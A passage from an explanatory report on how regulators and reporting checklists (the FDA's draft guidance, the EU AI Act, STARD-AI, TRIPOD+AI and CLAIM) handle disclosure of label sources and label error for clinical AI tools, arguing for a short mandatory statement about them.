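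| Labelling, including instructions | Users | The criteria or expertise used to determine it |
| Public summary | Anyone | Nothing specific |
| Model card, an optional fact sheet | Users or anyone | The reference standard, as one of several details about the data |

If clinicians supplied the labels, the application should also give their number and qualifications, what information they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied.

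The FDA asks for both the label's source and its error, which is more than many published studies provide. But it does not explain how makers should express uncertainty in the labels, or whether that uncertainty should affect the reported sensitivity. The ward tool's developers could report estimated error rates for their records, or simply state that the records are imperfect. The draft recommends confidence intervals for all performance figures, but these normally cover only sampling error.

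Variation between clinicians also measures only part of the label's error, because three reviewers who read the same notes and miss the same rescued patients will differ very little.

The draft gives weaker guidance on how the label should relate to the intended use. Its closest approach to a general rule is the recommendation that the standard reflect the clinical task. For devices that resemble questionnaires and measure "less well-defined patient parameters", the FDA adds that makers may need evidence of construct validity. Deterioration under ordinary care is arguably also poorly defined, but a tool that predicts it from vital signs does not much resemble a questionnaire, so this advice may not cover it.

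The FDA recognises that medical practice affects data, and warns that a model may learn misleading patterns from foreign data if the standard of care abroad differs from that in the United States. It asks makers who test on such data to explain the differences. The same reasoning applies within one American hospital, where asthmatics with pneumonia may be treated differently from other patients, but in the draft the FDA does not ask makers to describe such differences. It does warn that misleading patterns are particularly hard to find when the test data share them with the training data, as happened in Pittsburgh.

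Patients get information written for them only in some cases. Makers of devices intended for patients or caregivers should explain the risks and limitations in language those users can understand. The FDA counts patients and caregivers as users if they will operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. A ward patient whom a nurse checks more often because of a prediction does none of these things and so is not a user. A family deciding whether to continue life support might be, if the maker intended them to use the prediction.

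### The FDA's example of a public summary

The draft includes an invented summary for a tool that screens for "Disease X" using an electrocardiogram (ECG). A patient is labeled as having the disease if an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows that the wall of the left ventricle is at least 15 mm thick. In the summary's test on 25,000 patients, the tool found 4,200 of the 5,000 with the disease, a sensitivity of 84% (95% interval 82.9% to 85%).

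A reader can learn a lot from this summary, including the label's source and the cut-off. It does not give the error of the ultrasound measurement, although a small error can move a patient across the 15 mm line. Suppose the scan wrongly puts 2% of people without the disease above the line, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the scan's. The tool's true sensitivity would then be

$$\frac{0.168 - 0.02\times0.304}{0.20-0.02} \approx 90\%,$$

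where 0.168 is the share of patients positive on both tests, 0.304 the share positive on the tool and 0.20 the share positive on the scan. This is well outside the published interval.

The test also included only patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days after their ECG. Doctors usually have a reason to order a scan, so this may be another case of selective labels. The tool's stated benefit is screening where heart imaging may not be available, and the people screened there could be much healthier than the patients in the test. The summary assumes that 20% of the people screened have the disease, the same share as in the test. If the true share were 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 9% of positive results would be correct, compared with 55% in the test.

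The comparison with an existing device has problems too. The summary lists an echocardiogram as the "same" "ground truth" for training both devices, but gives no cut-off for the older one. It concludes that the new device performs better, with a sensitivity of 87% against 82%, but the 87% comes from data used during development. The separate test gave 84%, within the older device's interval of 78% to 85%.

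The FDA presents this example only as an illustration and notes that real summaries may need more information. But makers are likely to copy an official example, and this one would have been better with a sentence about the scan's error and how the patients were chosen.

In the invented study, the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity also had to be at least 75%. The ward tool, with 80% and an interval of 74% to 85%, would narrowly fail. With 10,000 patients and the same results, the lower end would rise to about 78% and the tool would pass. Under the assumed label error rates, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 67%.

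### American tools outside the FDA's review

Congress has excluded software for hospital administration from FDA review, along with decision-support software that meets certain criteria. One criterion is that a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The algorithm that used health costs to choose patients for extra care might well fall outside FDA review. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent changes to its policy on decision-support software as somewhat deregulatory.

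A separate US health department rule, HTI-1, partly filled this gap. It required makers of certified electronic health record software to give users a set list of facts about the predictive tools they supplied, including each tool's purpose, training data and measures of validity. The list did not include the label's error rate. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so they may no longer apply.

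### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and the ward tool would probably be one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements for these devices to 2 August 2028, a year after the last of the Act's rules were due to apply. Devices already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Existing medical device law continues to apply.

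The requirements may also become narrower before they take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new power for the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The power covers Articles 10, 13 and 15, which matter most for labels and accuracy.

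Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and makers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical analysis, interprets "accuracy" here more broadly than the share of correct predictions. The Commission has explained that it refers to how well a system can perform the task it was designed for. This definition is closer to Tal's view than to label-matching.

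However, developers decide what a tool's task is. If the ward tool's developers state that its purpose is to predict recorded transfers and deaths, most of the gap disappears on paper. The Act makes this harder because its definition of intended purpose also covers promotional and sales materials. Developers who advertise "early detection of deterioration" would struggle to argue that they meant only to predict transfers and deaths.

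Article 10, on data, comes closest to requiring makers to explain the gap between label and target. Makers must have suitable practices for labelling and for stating their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For the ward tool, the stated assumptions should include that a transfer or death represents deterioration under ordinary care. Makers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Sepsis alerts could be one such case if they prompt the tests and antibiotics used to define sepsis.

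Most of this information goes to the authorities and the bodies that assess devices. Under Article 13, hospitals must receive the declared accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", relevant information about the test data. A strict authority could require the ward tool's developers to mention the early treatment of patients, either as a circumstance affecting accuracy or as information about the test data. But the Act does not explicitly require developers to tell hospitals where the labels came from or how often they are wrong, so a lenient authority could accept "88% accuracy on 1,000 patients".

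Official guidance doesn't settle the matter yet. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that explains what level of accuracy is appropriate. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, but they expect it to concentrate on procedures and leave the difficult value judgements to makers. They identify four such judgements:

- which metrics to use;
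- how to balance them;
- which data to measure them on;
- what score is good enough.

Their main example is a tool that detects melanoma, and they treat its labels as a gold standard to simplify the analysis. This is reasonable for their purpose, but choosing a label also involves value judgements, and it affects the other four. A regulator could check every item on the list and still approve Tool C.

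Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage better methods of measuring accuracy, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology authorities. This is promising because metrology authorities already draw up uncertainty budgets for clocks and laboratory tests. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15 calls for.

### Reporting guidelines for researchers

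Researchers who publish studies of clinical AI can follow reporting checklists, which some journals require. The checklists apply to papers rather than products, but in some respects they cover more than regulators require.

STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and extends the 2015 STARD checklist. Under that checklist, authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and explain why they chose it. They should also report any treatment that patients received between the test and the reference standard. For the ward tool, this would mean reporting that nurses and doctors treated some patients early, between the tool's prediction and the end of the seven days.

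TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, so it suits the ward tool better. It recommends that authors define the outcome, explain how and when they assessed it and why they chose it, and consider whether the assessment was consistent across social groups. They should also describe relevant treatments and how they handled them in the analysis. If a paper on the pneumonia models had followed this advice, it would have had to discuss hospital treatment, but its authors might still have missed that asthmatics received more of it.

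CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, focuses on the people who make the labels. Its items cover the source of the annotations, the annotators' qualifications and how much their judgements varied.

STARD, TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM all cover the label's source, and CLAIM also covers one part of the label's error. The items on treatment in STARD and TRIPOD+AI are the most useful for a counterfactual target, and the FDA's draft has no equivalent. But authors can complete any of the three checklists without estimating how much the label differs from what a clinician wants to know.

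### What developers disclose in practice

Authors can describe a label correctly and still mislead readers about it. Kernahan and colleagues (2025) looked for invalid target variables in ten published designs for decision-support tools and found that imprecise wording obscured the designs' limitations.

A paper on the ward tool could mislead readers by defining the outcome correctly in its methods section but calling it "deterioration" everywhere else. A checklist would not prevent this, because the correct definition appears in the paper.

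Other studies do not disclose where their labels came from. A 2026 review of AI that outlines parts of the heart on CT scans found five. The omission matters because an expert may have drawn the outlines by hand or merely corrected another program's output. If the expert only corrected the output, a new program could score well by repeating the old program's mistakes, as the models that outlined neck bones did.

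This evidence is limited to ten designs and one kind of imaging, and it concerns published research. Companies may tell regulators much more in confidence. But a hospital choosing between two tools has to rely on public information, and the FDA's draft would let the maker decide whether to include the reference standard in the public summary.

### Would more disclosure be worth the trouble?

Developers already have a lot of paperwork. The European Union said one reason for amending the AI Act was that compliance was more burdensome than expected, which it attributed partly to delays in preparing technical standards. It also wants to avoid making companies document the same thing twice under different laws. Such duties are hardest on small companies, and a rule that drove them out of the market could deprive patients of useful tools.

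Critics can also argue that busy clinicians will not read the extra information, or will gain nothing from vague caveats. The FDA warns that additional information can sometimes detract from understanding.

These are good arguments against long disclosures, but weaker ones against a short statement in a fixed place. The ward tool's could read:

> The test labels are hospital records of transfer to intensive care or death within seven days. We want to know who would deteriorate under ordinary ward care, and we estimate that the labels are wrong about this for 6% of patients. That figure is a judgement, and nobody has measured the actual rate. Staff treated patients as usual, so patients they rescued count as not having deteriorated. The tool was trained on similar records and may repeat their errors.

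Developers could write most of this disclosure in an afternoon, because they must know what their labels are to test the tool. Those who follow the FDA's draft guidance will already have described the source and uncertainty of the reference standard in their application, so publishing a summary would take little extra work.

The error estimate is the expensive part, because measuring the error properly might require a panel to review hundreds of patients. Developers should therefore be allowed to write "not measured". Many would probably do so, but a hospital would still learn something from that, particularly if a competing developer had measured its error. A regulator could require a measurement for tools whose mistakes are most dangerous.

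The statement would be useful even if no nurse read it. Its main readers would be regulators and the hospital staff who choose which tools to buy. There are far fewer of them than nurses, and reading such documents is part of their job. They could have spotted that Tools A and B in the example above had different kinds of labels, and that Tool C had been tested on the same records it was trained on.

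Making the statement voluntary would probably not work, because a developer who admits to label errors may lose sales to a rival who says nothing. Requiring it of every developer would remove much of this disadvantage. It would also make the statements easier to compare, if the regulator specifies what they must contain.

Some developers might benefit from openness. The FDA cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, and reports that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But these results don't show that disclosure improves decisions.

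Alternatively, the regulator could choose one label for each type of device. The FDA already names the appropriate reference standard for particular types in some guidance and binding rules. A common label makes comparisons fairer and saves every hospital from judging the labels itself. For sepsis, it would stop developers from picking whichever definition gives the highest AUC. But if the chosen label misses certain patients, every developer will have a reason to build a tool that misses them too. Developers would still need to state how the common label differs from the intended use.

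Developers could also use a statement as an excuse not to fix a known problem. The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the Pittsburgh team had released the neural network with a note that it might underestimate the risk for asthmatics, a busy doctor could still have sent an asthmatic patient home. A regulator that learns of such a fault should require the developers to fix it or restrict the tool's use.

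Both regulators might be able to introduce the statement without a new law. The FDA could add the reference standard and its error to the recommended contents of public summaries, and make the statement a binding condition for device types where the gap between the labels and the target is likely to be large. In the EU, the Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, where it could explain that a known difference between the labels and the intended purpose is one of the circumstances affecting accuracy that makers must disclose to hospitals.
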